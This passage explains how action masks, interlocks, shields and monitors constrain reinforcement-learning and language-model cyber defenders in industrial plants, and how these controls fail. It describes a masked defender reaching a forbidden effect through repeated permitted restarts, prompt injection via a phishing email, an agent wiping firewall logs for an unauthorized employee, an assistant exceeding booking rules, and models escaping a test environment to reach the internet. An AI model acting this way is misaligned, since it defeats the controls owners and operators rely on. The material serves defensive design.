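Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, provide evidence of how strongly rewards shape a defender's choices. They trained defenders on a faster version of the second CAGE challenge, in which an attacker moves from user machines through enterprise machines to an operational server. All the defenders had the same actions. Some trained with the challenge's default reward, which combines many penalties. Others trained with a "sparse positive" reward, which gives one point for each step in which no machine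 is compromised and the attacker is still confined to the user subnet. For each reward, the researchers trained 25 defenders and evaluated them in runs of 100 steps:

| Average per run | Default reward | Sparse positive reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restorations of user machines | 16.31 | 62.93 |
| Restorations of enterprise machines | 57.36 | 3.01 |
| Times the attacker held privileged access to user machines | 4.20 | 20.64 |
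| Times the attacker held privileged access to enterprise machines | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Successful attacks on the operational server's service | 0.03 | 0.28 |

The default penalties help explain the difference. Restoring any machine incurs a penalty of 1 point. A compromised user machine incurs 0.1 points per step, so counting only these penalties, restoring it lowers the total only if it would otherwise have stayed compromised for more than ten steps. A compromised enterprise machine incurs 1 point per step, so restoring it lowers the total if it would otherwise have stayed compromised for more than one step. Bates and colleagues argue that this biases defenders toward enterprise machines, although the attacker has to go through user machines first.

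The defenders with the default reward protected the operational server's service slightly better. Bates and colleagues suggest that the best strategy under that reward may be to sacrifice the enterprise machines and keep the attacker stuck close to its target, which they consider untenable in a real network. Another possible explanation is that the other defenders needed more exploration or better training settings. The other defenders' preference for user machines is not very surprising, because their reward explicitly depends on keeping the attacker there.

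In a simpler simulator, the defender could scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy. Defenders with the sparse positive reward restored a machine at every step when the attacker moved first, but placed decoys in more than 99% of steps when the defender moved first. After Lee and colleagues added the narrower actions, their trained defender also adapted. It used neither decoys nor full disconnection on the small network, and it shifted between the narrower actions when it faced new attackers, without retraining.

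These experiments show that training shifts a defender toward the permitted actions that earn more reward. None of them forbade a useful action and then checked whether the defender achieved the same effect another way. It is reasonable to infer that training would lead it to do so, because a mask removes an action but leaves the reward for its effect unchanged.

The 12-device table forbids "contain" on the pump controllers but permits "recover," which restarts them. Suppose the simulator treats a controller as unable to spread malware while it restarts, and a restart takes two steps. A defender could then stop an infected pump controller from spreading malware by restarting it 25 times in a 50-step run, which would keep it offline throughout. The executor would accept every command because each one is permitted, but the pump would be as useless as if the defender had disconnected it.

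The operator screens are another example. The table permits disconnecting either screen because the other one still works, but disconnecting both leaves the operators with no view of the process. A static table can't forbid the combination without forbidding at least one of the actions entirely. Forbidding only the combination requires checking the current state or earlier actions.

A defender can learn only the routes that its simulator contains. If the simulator has no nightly correction file, training can't teach the defender either to exploit that file or to avoid it. The owner therefore needs to test the policy and also use a drawing of the real plant to work out what the defender can reach.

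Tests for substitution should measure effects instead of commands. Any masked defender would issue zero "contain" commands, but counting the steps each controller spends out of service would reveal the repeated restarts. Developers comparing defenders trained with and without the permission mask should include the out-of-service count. If the mask barely reduces it, the defender has probably found a permitted way to do what the mask was meant to prevent.

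## When can a mask that depends on the system's state be trusted?

Unlike a static table, a state-dependent mask can let a defender disconnect either operator screen but not both, because it checks whether the other screen works before allowing the action. But such a mask is only as reliable as its measurements, and during an attack some of them may come from machines the attacker controls.

### A mask driven by alerts

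The mask on the simulated ship forbids containing a device that shows no alert. In the hard setting, an infected device raises an alert with a probability of 0.75 at each step, so the mask forbids the right response a quarter of the time. Alerts are also slowest in the earliest stages of an attack, when a quick response would help most. Wilson and colleagues made the delay longest there because early malicious activity is harder to tell apart from a user's ordinary work.

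False alerts cause the opposite error. Each healthy device has a 3% chance of raising one at each step, so with 20 healthy devices the chance of at least one false alert is:

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

The mask therefore lets the defender cut off a healthy machine in almost half of all steps. The policy may still leave the machine alone, but the mask no longer prevents the defender from cutting it off. If one more device really is infected, the network produces an average of 0.75 true alerts and 0.6 false ones per step, so about 44% of alerts are false.

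A designer can change the rule, but most changes reduce one error by increasing the other:

| Rule for allowing "contain" | Chance of blocking it on an infected device | Chance of allowing it on at least one of 20 healthy devices |
|---|---|---|
| An alert at this step | 25% | 46% |
| An alert at this step or the previous one | 6% | 70% |
| Alerts at both steps | 44% | 2% |
| Alerts from at least two of three separate detectors | 16% | 5% |

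The last rule reduces both errors, but it needs three detectors, each as good as the original.

All these figures ignore alert delays and assume that errors are independent across devices, steps and detectors, but real errors often aren't. A software update might make all 20 devices look suspicious at once. If false alerts always came together like this, the chance of seeing any at a given step would be only 3%, but the mask would expose every healthy device at the same time. Missed alerts can also share a cause. Detection software that doesn't recognize a new piece of malware misses it at every step, so the mask blocks containment of the infected device for the whole run.

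An attacker who can influence the alerts can cause both errors on purpose. Malware can stop the monitoring program on the machine it has infected, which also stops the alerts, so the mask prevents the defender from containing that machine. It can also fake an attack on a healthy machine, which makes the mask allow the defender to disconnect that machine.

A fixed zone rule doesn't take the system's state as input. A firewall that blocks all writes to the refinery's safety zone blocks them whatever the alerts show. An attacker might take over the firewall, as happened at the Polish wind farms, but can't open it by faking a measurement. The drawback is that the rule stays in force even when an exception would be sensible.

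### Interlocks and permissives

A state-dependent mask is therefore closer to the permissives and interlocks that engineers have long used than to a zone. Permissives and interlocks block a command until certain measured conditions hold. LibreTexts' *Permissive and Interlock Circuits* gives the example of a large furnace. Its burners can start only after switches confirm several conditions, called permissives, including the fuel pressure, the air flow, and the positions of the exhaust damper and the access door.

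The terms "permissive" and "interlock" overlap in practice, but Rockwell Automation's *Process Interlocks (PINTLK)*, which documents a ready-made controller instruction, separates them by timing. A permissive matters only when equipment starts, while an interlock keeps checking afterwards and can stop equipment that is already running. An interlock can also latch, staying triggered until someone resets it, even if the measurement returns to normal.

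An action mask works like a permissive, because the program consults it only when the agent chooses an action. Suppose the small plant's mask allows the defender to contain the tank controller only while the heater is off. The defender does so, and ten minutes later the controller's own program switches the heater on for the next batch. The tank is now heating and the operators can't monitor it, although the mask worked as designed. An interlock could prevent this by keeping the heater off while the controller is disconnected.

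Siemens describes two kinds of industrial lock in a training text on functional safety. Locking circuits prevent signals with opposite effects from being on together, and sequence locks also enforce an order. The ship's mask rule that the defender must contain a device before it can eradicate an infection is a kind of sequence lock.

Designers of interlocks also decide what happens when a signal is bad. According to the trade website Inst Tools, a permissive interlock leaves its safe or default position only if certain conditions are true, and poor signal quality counts as a failure of those conditions. For a furnace, the default is no flame, which is nearly always safe. A defender's mask may have no comparably safe default. If the alert signal fails, blocking "contain" can let an infection spread, while allowing it can let the defender disconnect healthy machines. An attacker who can cut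 the signal can trigger whichever default the designer chose.

Operators sometimes need to override an interlock. The OPC Foundation's *Interlocks*, part of a specification for subsea oil and gas equipment, describes interlocks that prevent or warn against an undesired command and that operators with the right access level can override. A learned defender shouldn't have that access, because training would teach it to override its own mask whenever doing so earned more reward.

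### How safety engineers treat the sensors

Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, a protective function includes the sensor, the logic and the device that acts, such as a valve or switch. The reliability target applies to the whole function, and the parts' probabilities of failure roughly add up. If the small plant's cutout has a sensor that fails 1% of the time when needed, logic that fails 0.1% of the time and a switch that fails 0.5% of the time, the total is about 1.6%. That is too high for safety integrity level 2, even though the logic rarely fails.

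By the same reasoning, a mask that relies on alerts that miss a quarter of infections will be wrong about a quarter of infected devices, even if its code is perfect. A safety function that failed that often would not reach even safety integrity level 1, which allows at most one failure in ten demands.

Sensors can fail without anyone noticing, so the standard also requires periodic tests. The average chance that a single sensor has failed unnoticed is roughly its yearly rate of such failures multiplied by half the number of years between tests. For a sensor that fails this way once every 50 years, the chance is 1% with yearly tests and 5% with a test every five years. An owner could also test a mask's inputs periodically, for example by running a harmless imitation of malware on a workstation each month to check that an alert appears.

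Independence matters as much as testing. If the cutout used the tank controller's thermometer and that thermometer stuck at 50 °C, the controller would keep heating and the cutout would not trip. The small plant avoids this by giving the cutout its own sensor. Engineers also use voting, often acting when two of three sensors agree, as in the last row of the table above. They allow separately for common causes of failure, because three sensors on one blocked pipe can fail together. Three malware detectors that read the same log have a similar weakness.

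These calculations assume that failures are accidental. An attacker can cause several at once and choose when they happen, so the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 also requires a security risk assessment of the safety system.

Even an accurate, independent sensor may not be enough, because an attacker may be able to change the state it measures. Suppose the mask gets the heater's status from a current sensor on the heater's power cable, wired directly to the executor. Malware on the tank controller can't forge that signal, but it can switch the heater on, and the mask will then correctly block the defender from disconnecting the controller.

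### How a shield decides

An interlock usually checks a few current conditions, while a shield also works out where an action could lead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). To build one, a designer supplies a model of how the system changes from step to step and a safety property, such as "the liquid never exceeds 80 °C." A program then finds the states from which that property can be maintained forever. In those states, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

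Suppose the liquid in the small plant warms by 5 °C per step while the heater is on. Containment of the tank controller lasts three steps, during which the operators can't switch the heater off. The model assumes that they otherwise always switch it off in time.

| Temperature when containment starts | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 65 °C | 70 °C | 75 °C | Allow |
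| 65 °C | 70 °C | 75 °C | 80 °C | Allow |
| 70 °C | 75 °C | 80 °C | 85 °C | Block |

At 70 °C, a check that looked only one step ahead would allow the action, because 75 °C is within the limit. The program avoids this mistake by working backward. It first rules out 80 °C with one step of containment left, because the temperature must exceed the limit at the next step. It then rules out 75 °C with two steps left, because that leads to the state it has just ruled out. It stops when it finds no more states to rule out. The state of 70 °C with the controller connected remains, because the defender can wait.

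This shield is less restrictive than the rule against ever containing the controller while the heater is on. But it depends on the figure of 5 °C. If the tank is half full and the liquid warms by 6 °C per step, containment from 65 °C ends at 83 °C. (The cutout should still act, but the shield is supposed to avoid needing it.)

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) distinguishes masking, which restricts the choice to safe actions, from replacement, which swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one, and projection, which picks the closest safe action. Correcting a choice afterwards often takes less computation, since the program has to find only one safe action instead of all of them. But it can leave the agent lingering or stuck at the edge of the safe region. All three methods usually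 require a conservative model to give a hard guarantee.

### What a monitor can enforce

A shield can't enforce every rule a plant owner might want. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which security policies a program can enforce by monitoring another program as it runs and stopping it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor has a record only of the steps so far, so it can't enforce rules that depend on what the program will do later or would have done in different circumstances.

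This limits the monitor to safety properties, where any violation happens at a definite moment. "The defender never sends a command to a cutout" is a safety property. "The defender eventually returns every disconnected workstation to service" is not, because there is no particular moment when the defender has definitely broken it. A rule that network traffic must reveal nothing about a secret recipe is also not a safety property, because checking it means comparing what happened with what would have happened under a different recipe. According to Schneider, substituting an acceptable step instead of stopping the program makes no material difference.

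A shield uses a model to predict future states, which gives the shield information that this kind of monitor lacks. In the heating example, a monitor that watched only the temperature would detect the problem at 85 °C, too late to prevent it.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent, from actions it can only observe. A monitor on a defender can prevent the defender's commands, but it can't prevent the liquid from warming or an attacker from moving to another machine. A mask on the defender can therefore guarantee that the defender never disconnects the tank controller, but not that no attacker ever reaches it.

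### When some risk is unavoidable

The original shields block any action that could lead to a bad state, even if that outcome is unlikely. In many systems this rules out almost every action, so researchers developed probabilistic shields, which tolerate some risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the common version, called a δ-shield, gives no guarantee about the overall risk.

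A δ-shield compares the risk of each action with the lowest risk possible in the current state. With δ set to 0.5, it allows any action that at most doubles that minimum. In an example from the paper, an agent passes through three stages, and the last has an unavoidable 10% chance of failure. At each of the first two stages, the agent can take a shortcut that adds a 10% chance of failing there. The owner will accept a total risk of 20%. Either shortcut alone brings the total to 19%, which is less than double the 10% minimum, so the δ-shield allows the shortcut at both stages. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, which exceeds the owner's limit.

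Remembering earlier risks helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a process with only five states for which no shield can both keep the risk within the limit and leave every safe policy alone. The proof uses something like a coin toss:

1. The process moves to room A or room B, each with a probability of one half. In both rooms, the agent can choose a harmless action or a fatal one. The limit is 50%.
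2. A policy that chooses the fatal action only in room A has a total risk of 50%, so it is acceptable. So is a policy that chooses it only in room B.
3. A policy that chooses it in both rooms always fails, so the shield has to intervene in at least one of them.
4. A shield that sees the agent choose the fatal action in room A can't know what the agent would have done in room B. If it intervenes in A, it disturbs the acceptable policy that is fatal only there. If it intervenes in B instead, it disturbs the other one.

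A shield has difficulty enforcing a limit on probability because the limit depends on all the runs that could happen, and the shield observes only one. Schneider's monitor has the same difficulty.

Heck and colleagues propose "saturated" shields, which keep the total risk within the limit and can't allow any further policies without exceeding it. In the example, one such shield permits the fatal action in room A but never in room B. The researchers approximate saturated shields by adding one choice at a time and checking the total risk after each. They can do this offline from logs of an agent's behavior, or online between runs. Updating the shield during a run would be unsafe, because it would permit the fatal action in whichever room the agent entered.

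The table gives results for agents that pursued reward without regard for safety, in a power-management task and a drone-delivery task:

| Shield | Power management, limit 5%: risk | Power management: actions allowed | Drone delivery, limit 20%: risk | Drone delivery: actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original kind | 0% | 77% | 0% | 21% |
| δ-shield that adds a fixed allowance | 48% | 100% | 24% | 100% |
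| Built online | 4.7% | 84% | 16% | 54% |
| Built offline | 5.0% | 85% | 20% | 66% |

In both tasks, the δ-shield allowed every action, so it had no effect. The new shields stayed within the limits and allowed more than the original kind. In some other tests they allowed hardly anything extra, and they all require complete knowledge of the model, including its probabilities. The largest model had about 87,000 states.

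### When the model is wrong

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that the probabilities are known. They sample each action many times in a simulator and calculate a range for each probability instead of a single estimate. The shield then uses the worst value in each range.

The range matters most for events that haven't happened yet. If a controller restarts 100 times in a simulator without a fault, the single best estimate of the fault probability is zero. The paper's method gives an upper limit of 3.6% for this one probability at 95% confidence. After only 10 restarts the limit is 31%, and after 20,000 it is about 0.02%. A real model contains many probabilities, so each range has to be wider to give 95% confidence that all the ranges are correct.

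The shield also keeps a budget for the remaining risk. If the owner accepts a 5% chance of violating the property, the agent starts with a budget of 0.05. At each step, it assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the average of these budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, can't exceed its current budget. An agent that takes a risk early can therefore take less risk later, which avoids the δ-shield's mistake.

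The experiments used two versions of each of three tasks, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. Shields based on ranges met the safety threshold throughout, while shields based on single estimates often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no valid shield existed. Each evaluation used only 15 runs, so the mathematical proof is stronger evidence of safety than the experiments.

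The guarantee covers only the process that produced the samples. If a simulator produced them, the guarantee covers the simulator and not the plant. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator needs further work before it can represent a real ship's system. Attackers can also change their behavior after someone collects the samples, so a range based on 20,000 runs of one attacker may not include the next attacker's behavior.

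### A shield as a mask

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) connects shields directly to action masks. Its software calculates the risk of every action in every state before training. At each step it gives the agent a list of allowed and forbidden actions, which standard training programs can use as a mask. If every action exceeds the risk threshold, the mask allows the least risky ones so that the agent always has an action to choose.

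They tested it in MiniGrid, a set of simple worlds made of square tiles. In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping sideways. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, masked agents learned quickly and had few accidents. An unmasked agent kept having accidents throughout training, even after it had learned to earn a reasonable reward. The thresholds apply to each action separately, so Heck and colleagues' objection seems to apply here too, since several allowed risks can add up to more than the threshold.

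Another test avoids this problem by setting the threshold to zero. The agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The shield's model treated the opponent as always making the worst possible move for the agent. The masked agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the opponent, while the unmasked one kept getting caught. This worst-case reasoning looks well suited to cyber defense, but the agent in this test could see where its opponent was.

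The software currently handles only small numbers of states. It also usually needs a user-written function that translates the agent's observations into a state of the model. This translation is automatic in MiniGrid, but in a plant the function would have to infer from alerts which machines are infected, so any errors in the alerts would carry over into the state.

### Separate masks for several agents

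A plant might have one defender for each production line, each able to disconnect one of the two operator screens. Disconnecting both would be unsafe, so if neither defender knows what the other is about to do, each mask must assume the other screen will be disconnected and forbid the action. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an example with the same structure, in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and the result is unsafe only if both choose 1.

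The solution is a contract that gives each agent an obligation. If the defender for line 2 must never disconnect its screen, the defender for line 1 may disconnect the other screen. Before training, a program checks that the obligations together imply the overall safety property and that each agent can always meet its own. It then turns the result into a separate mask for each agent. The agents don't have to communicate while they act, because every combination of allowed actions is safe.

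In the largest of the six test environments, the search considered up to 12,001 possible contracts and certified up to 390. During training, another program tried different certified contracts to find one that earned a high reward, switching only between runs. In three of the environments, ordinary separate masks were impossible to build for the chosen safety rules.

The method assumes that the model captures everything relevant to safety and that each agent can work out its own mask from what it observes. It also assumes that every mask stays in force. If an attacker takes over the second defender and ignores its promise, the first defender's mask will still allow it to disconnect its own screen. The executor should therefore enforce both masks.

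### A model with a hidden attacker

A defender on a real network can't observe its attacker directly. *Ask the Expert* (2026), which trains defenders on the first two CAGE challenges, gives them only delayed and partial observations from alerts and network data. These show the effects of a compromise but never the attacker's location or plans. The study uses one attacker that heads straight for the operational server and another that sweeps through each subnet on the way. A shield that modeled only the direct attacker would be wrong about the other.

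When part of the system's state is hidden, a shield can track every state the system might be in and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that the number of these possible states can grow exponentially with the number of observations that fit more than one state, and uses smaller shields to limit this growth. A plant with 12 devices, each either infected or clean, has 4,096 possible combinations.

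The larger problem is that alerts rarely rule anything out. On the simulated ship, an infected device has about a one-in-a-million chance of raising no alert for ten steps in a row, if delays don't matter and the steps are independent. A device that stays silent that long is almost certainly clean, but a shield that considers every possible state must still treat it as possibly infected. A probabilistic shield could use these odds, but they would be wrong if an attacker had disabled the device's monitoring software, because the device would then raise no alerts at all.

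Researchers are working on parts of this problem. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) deals with agents whose perception is unreliable, and *Shielded Analysis* (2026) deals with certifying whether a system can be defended against an adversary.

Safety properties that don't depend on where the attacker is may be more practical for a plant. "Never disconnect the last working operator screen" and "never disconnect a tank controller while its heater is on" involve only the defender's own commands and a few physical facts. In the plant with 12 devices, a model for these rules needs two heaters, four controller connections and two screens. If each has two conditions, there are 2⁸ = 256 states, few enough to test them all. The executor could read the heaters' status from current sensors and the connections from the network switch, without using any alerts.

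The model must include the attacker again if the owner wants a stronger guarantee, that the operators always have a working screen even if the attacker can disable one at any moment. With two screens, the defender can never disconnect either, because the attacker might disable the other. A third screen would let the defender disconnect one. If the attacker can disable every screen, no mask on the defender can guarantee a working one, and the operators need a way to check and control the tanks by hand.

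The owner can test a state-dependent mask one input at a time by freezing, cutting and then forging the signal, and recording which actions the mask allows or blocks in each case. If one forged alert can make the mask allow an action that could damage the process, the owner should forbid that action in the static table or make it depend on a measurement that is harder to fake.

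## Does the same approach fit AI agents that use software tools?

Network zones work almost unchanged for agents built on language models, because a firewall in front of the agent's machine blocks a forbidden message however the agent produced it. Action masking works only if the owner gives the agent a few narrow tools, since an agent with a command line composes its own actions and nobody can list them all to remove the dangerous ones.

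### When the agent writes the action

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add a program that sends the model a task and descriptions of some tools, such as "search the alerts" or "contain a device." The model outputs the name of a tool and its arguments, such as which device to contain. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the earlier text, and sends it all back to the model to get the next step.

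The plant with 12 devices could replace its learned defender with an agent of this kind and keep its permission table. If "contain," "eradicate" and "recover" each take one device name, the agent still has 37 actions, including "wait," and the executor can still refuse 14 of them.

Suppose the owner adds a tool called "run a command" so that the agent can investigate unusual faults on the engineering workstation. Its one argument is free text, and 20 keyboard characters alone can form about 3.6 × 10³⁹ different strings. Nearly all are gibberish, but some are commands that delete files, change passwords or start other programs. The owner's table would have a single mark covering all of these strings.

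Programmers can still apply a mask inside the model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it picks each token by applying softmax to a set of scores, much as a learned defender picks an action. A program can mask every token that doesn't fit a template, which can ensure that a reply names a real device or a temperature between 40 °C and 80 °C. A template for a command line ensures only that the command is well formed. Masking the word "delete" wouldn't protect a file, because the agent could overwrite the file instead.

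Language models also read instructions and data in the same stream of text, whereas a learned defender receives alerts as numbers. False alerts can mislead a learned defender about the state of the network. With a language model, an attacker can hide an instruction in the data and give the model a new goal, which is known as prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

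### Language models as defenders in CAGE 4

Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, gave language models a short list of actions. The models controlled defenders in CAGE Challenge 4, the competition with a segmented military network. At each step, the model received fixed instructions that defined the available actions, along with a plain-language description of recent events. It had to reply in a set format with one action and a reason. If the software couldn't interpret the reply, the defender did nothing for that step.

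The paper describes no action mask. The software that read the replies did part of a mask's job, since a model couldn't use a command the simulator didn't have. The wording of the instructions also influenced the choices. When the researchers left "remove" undefined, the model treated it as a command to disconnect a machine, but it deletes malicious processes. They also warned the model that "restore" and blocking traffic could disrupt users, and they suspect that this made it avoid both actions. A warning in the instructions therefore works like a soft mask, which makes an action less likely without ruling it out.

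A team of five defenders running GPT-4o-mini averaged −2,547 points against several attackers, compared with −493 for a team of KEEP defenders trained by reinforcement learning. The GPT-4o-mini team also took about 104 times as long to run. Against an attacker that concentrated on critical services, the language models scored worse than no defense, though Castro and colleagues partly attribute this to the scoring, which penalizes lost service more than an attacker's control of machines. Each experiment had only two runs, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are not a reliable measure of how current models would perform.

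The models also made mistakes that a list of actions can't prevent. Sometimes a model misread which defender had sent a warning, or changed the meaning of an action when explaining its choice. A command could be valid even when the model's reason for choosing it was wrong.

### Tools, arguments and networks

An owner can limit a tool-using agent in three main ways:

| Limit | Closest counterpart | What it can stop in the small plant | What it leaves open |
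|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | Static permission mask | Any use of the tool that sets tank temperatures | Everything an allowed command line can do |
| Limits on arguments | Finer permission mask, which can depend on the state | A target of 160 °C | A target of 70 °C for a batch that needs 50 °C |
| Network isolation of the agent's machine | Zone and conduits | Any message from that machine to the tank controller | A harmful message over a permitted link |

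The executor needs its own list of permitted tools, separate from the model's instructions, because the model may still generate a call to a tool that those instructions leave out. ASD's ACSC also recommends approving specific versions of each tool. An update can add a function that nobody has assessed, whereas actions in a simulator rarely change in this way.

Tools can also influence the agent's choices. According to ASD's ACSC, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and a tool's output can carry instructions back to the model. A supplier might describe its diagnostic tool as the best first step for any fault, and the agent might then use it when checking the alerts would be enough. ASD's ACSC therefore recommends a standard format for descriptions that avoids persuasive language.

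Limits on arguments can make a broad tool narrow. If the temperature tool accepts either of two tanks and a whole number from 40 to 80, it has 2 × 41 = 82 possible calls, few enough to test them all. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published with seven partner agencies in January 2026, recommends the same kind of check for messages between industrial networks. It advises owners to admit only traffic with the expected structure and values, and to decode any encoded content before checking it. The advice concerns connections in general, but an executor could apply it to an agent's tool calls.

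A scenario from ASD's ACSC shows why such limits matter. An organization gives an agent broad permission to write files so that it can install software updates. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the employee isn't in the group allowed to do this. Limiting which folders the agent can write to would protect the logs. A list of allowed tools wouldn't, because the agent needs its file-writing tool to install the patch.

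The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes news reports of a milder case from August 2026, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it. The booking system could have prevented the removal by letting the assistant edit only its own user's bookings.

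Network isolation suits the command line better than the other two limits do. The executor can check the text of a command, but it may not detect what a program started by that command does next. A firewall outside the machine applies to all of these programs, including a script the agent has just written. If the agent has no conduit to the tank controllers, the owner doesn't need to predict every command that could harm them. The owner still has to check for indirect routes, such as a file that the engineering workstation loads every night.

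The isolation also has to withstand the agent itself. ASD (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's models had left their intended environment and gained internet access during a test of their cyber capabilities, which OpenAI deliberately ran without the usual deployment safeguards. Unlike a learned defender, a language model already has general knowledge of how networks and software work, which makes physical separation more attractive than a software setting that the agent might be able to reach.

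An owner can combine the limits by dividing the work between agents. ASD's ACSC suggests separate roles such as "reader" and "actuator." In the plant, one agent could read alerts and suppliers' web pages but have no tools that change anything. It would send a second agent a short report in a fixed format, with a device name and one of five fault codes. The second agent would have only the narrow tools from the table and no internet access. An attacker could still trick the first agent into reporting the wrong fault, but would find it much harder to pass a hidden instruction to the second.

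### What official guidance asks for

Three sets of guidance cover parts of this problem. CISA worked with agencies in six other countries on the December 2025 principles for AI in industrial systems. The other two are NCSC's principles for industrial connections and the guidance on AI agents from ASD's ACSC.

| | AI in industrial systems (December 2025) | Industrial connections (January 2026) | AI agents (May 2026) |
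|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Push data out to the AI system and give it no lasting way in | Use zones and conduits, and strictly regulate traffic between zones | Isolate agents and put high-risk ones in separate domains |
| Privileges | Control access and give the AI its own identity in the logs | Give people and machines only the permissions an action needs | Give agents minimal permissions and a list of approved tools |
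| Human approval | Limit AI control of equipment without a person in the loop | Name a senior owner for the risk of each new connection | Require human approval for high-stakes actions |
| Safety decisions | Don't leave them to language models | Don't let connections compromise safety | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |

None of this is binding. CISA describes every action in its principles as voluntary, and NCSC presents its own as goals, not minimum requirements.

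CISA is firmest on safety decisions, which protect people and equipment from physical harm. It writes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments, because they can invent plausible but false information. Models have improved since December 2025, but greater ability wouldn't be enough on its own. An owner has to show that a temperature cutout meets its safety integrity level before relying on it, and would need the same kind of evidence for a language model.

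The advice on segmentation mostly rules out agents that act inside the plant. Under CISA's preferred design, the industrial network sends out data or summaries, and the AI system analyzes them elsewhere. NCSC advises that monitoring and analytics systems should have no direct control over industrial equipment. Under this advice, an agent could study yesterday's temperatures and recommend a repair, but it couldn't disconnect an infected workstation. To permit that, the owner would have to treat the agent as a control system and protect it accordingly.

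NCSC also advises owners to administer a system only from a computer they trust at least as much as that system. A computer running an agent that reads emails or web pages would not meet this standard for managing a tank controller, because anyone who can email the agent can add text to its input.

An agent's privileges need to be checked at every tool call. ASD's ACSC warns that if software checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. It also recommends that agents be unable to change their own privileges or write to logs. In another of its examples, an agent told to maximize a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots, which is a good reason to keep security settings outside an agent's control.

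Human approval works best with narrow tools. An operator can judge within a few seconds a request to contain pump controller 2, but judging a 40-line script takes skill and time. An operator who gets many such scripts will probably start approving them unread. Reviewing actions afterwards is risky too. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

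ASD's ACSC suggests having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and adding a person when the stakes are high. Using several agents helps less if they share a model and read the same text, because one instruction hidden in that text could lead them all to approve an action they should reject.

The restriction to low-risk tasks is hard to apply to cyber defense. ASD writes that AI agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, but disconnecting machines in a working plant is not a low-risk task. ASD advises starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and expanding an agent's privileges as confidence grows. In a plant, an agent could explain alerts for several months before it gets permission to contain threats.

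### Essential functions in the cloud

Many companies use language models that run on a provider's servers, so it matters what IEC 62443 allows outside the plant. The industry alliance ISAGCA and the certification program ISASecure presented a paper on cloud services in industrial control. According to ISA's summary, risk assessment, zones and conduits can all apply to systems with cloud functions, but implementing essential functions in the cloud does not meet the standard. Under the paper's approach, a cloud function would also fall within the standard's scope if it can change the physical state of equipment, directly or indirectly.

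By that criterion, a model that writes commands for a plant's agent is in scope, even if the model's provider doesn't know about the plant. The NCSC wants all connections to start inside the industrial network, so that outsiders find no open port. An agent in the plant meets this rule when it contacts the provider, but the reply comes back over the same connection and may contain a command. A data diode would block the reply, but the agent needs the reply to work.

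The alliance's position on essential functions fits the standard's requirement for island mode at the higher security levels. If operators could see the tank's temperature only through a cloud service, cutting the outside link would prevent them from seeing it.

In December 2025, IEC published part 1-6 of the standard, which covers the industrial internet of things, meaning industrial devices that communicate over wider networks and may use cloud services. It is a "publicly available specification," a provisional document that expires after four years. Its introduction says companies can now spread the functions of a single device across a network that includes cloud services. It says owners should think of zones and conduits as virtual as well as physical, and it neither repeats nor rejects the alliance's conclusion about essential functions. Part 1-6 gives recommendations and points to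 requirements elsewhere in the series, so any prohibition would have to come from those requirements. For now, the conclusion is best understood as the alliance's interpretation of them.

An owner can test whether the plant depends on the internet by disconnecting it for an hour during a planned exercise. The agent may stop, but the operators should still be able to see and control the tanks, and the cutouts should still work. CISA likewise recommends that any process using AI be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control. Running a model on a server inside the plant would remove that dependence, but the model could still make the mistakes that led CISA to advise against using such models for safety decisions.
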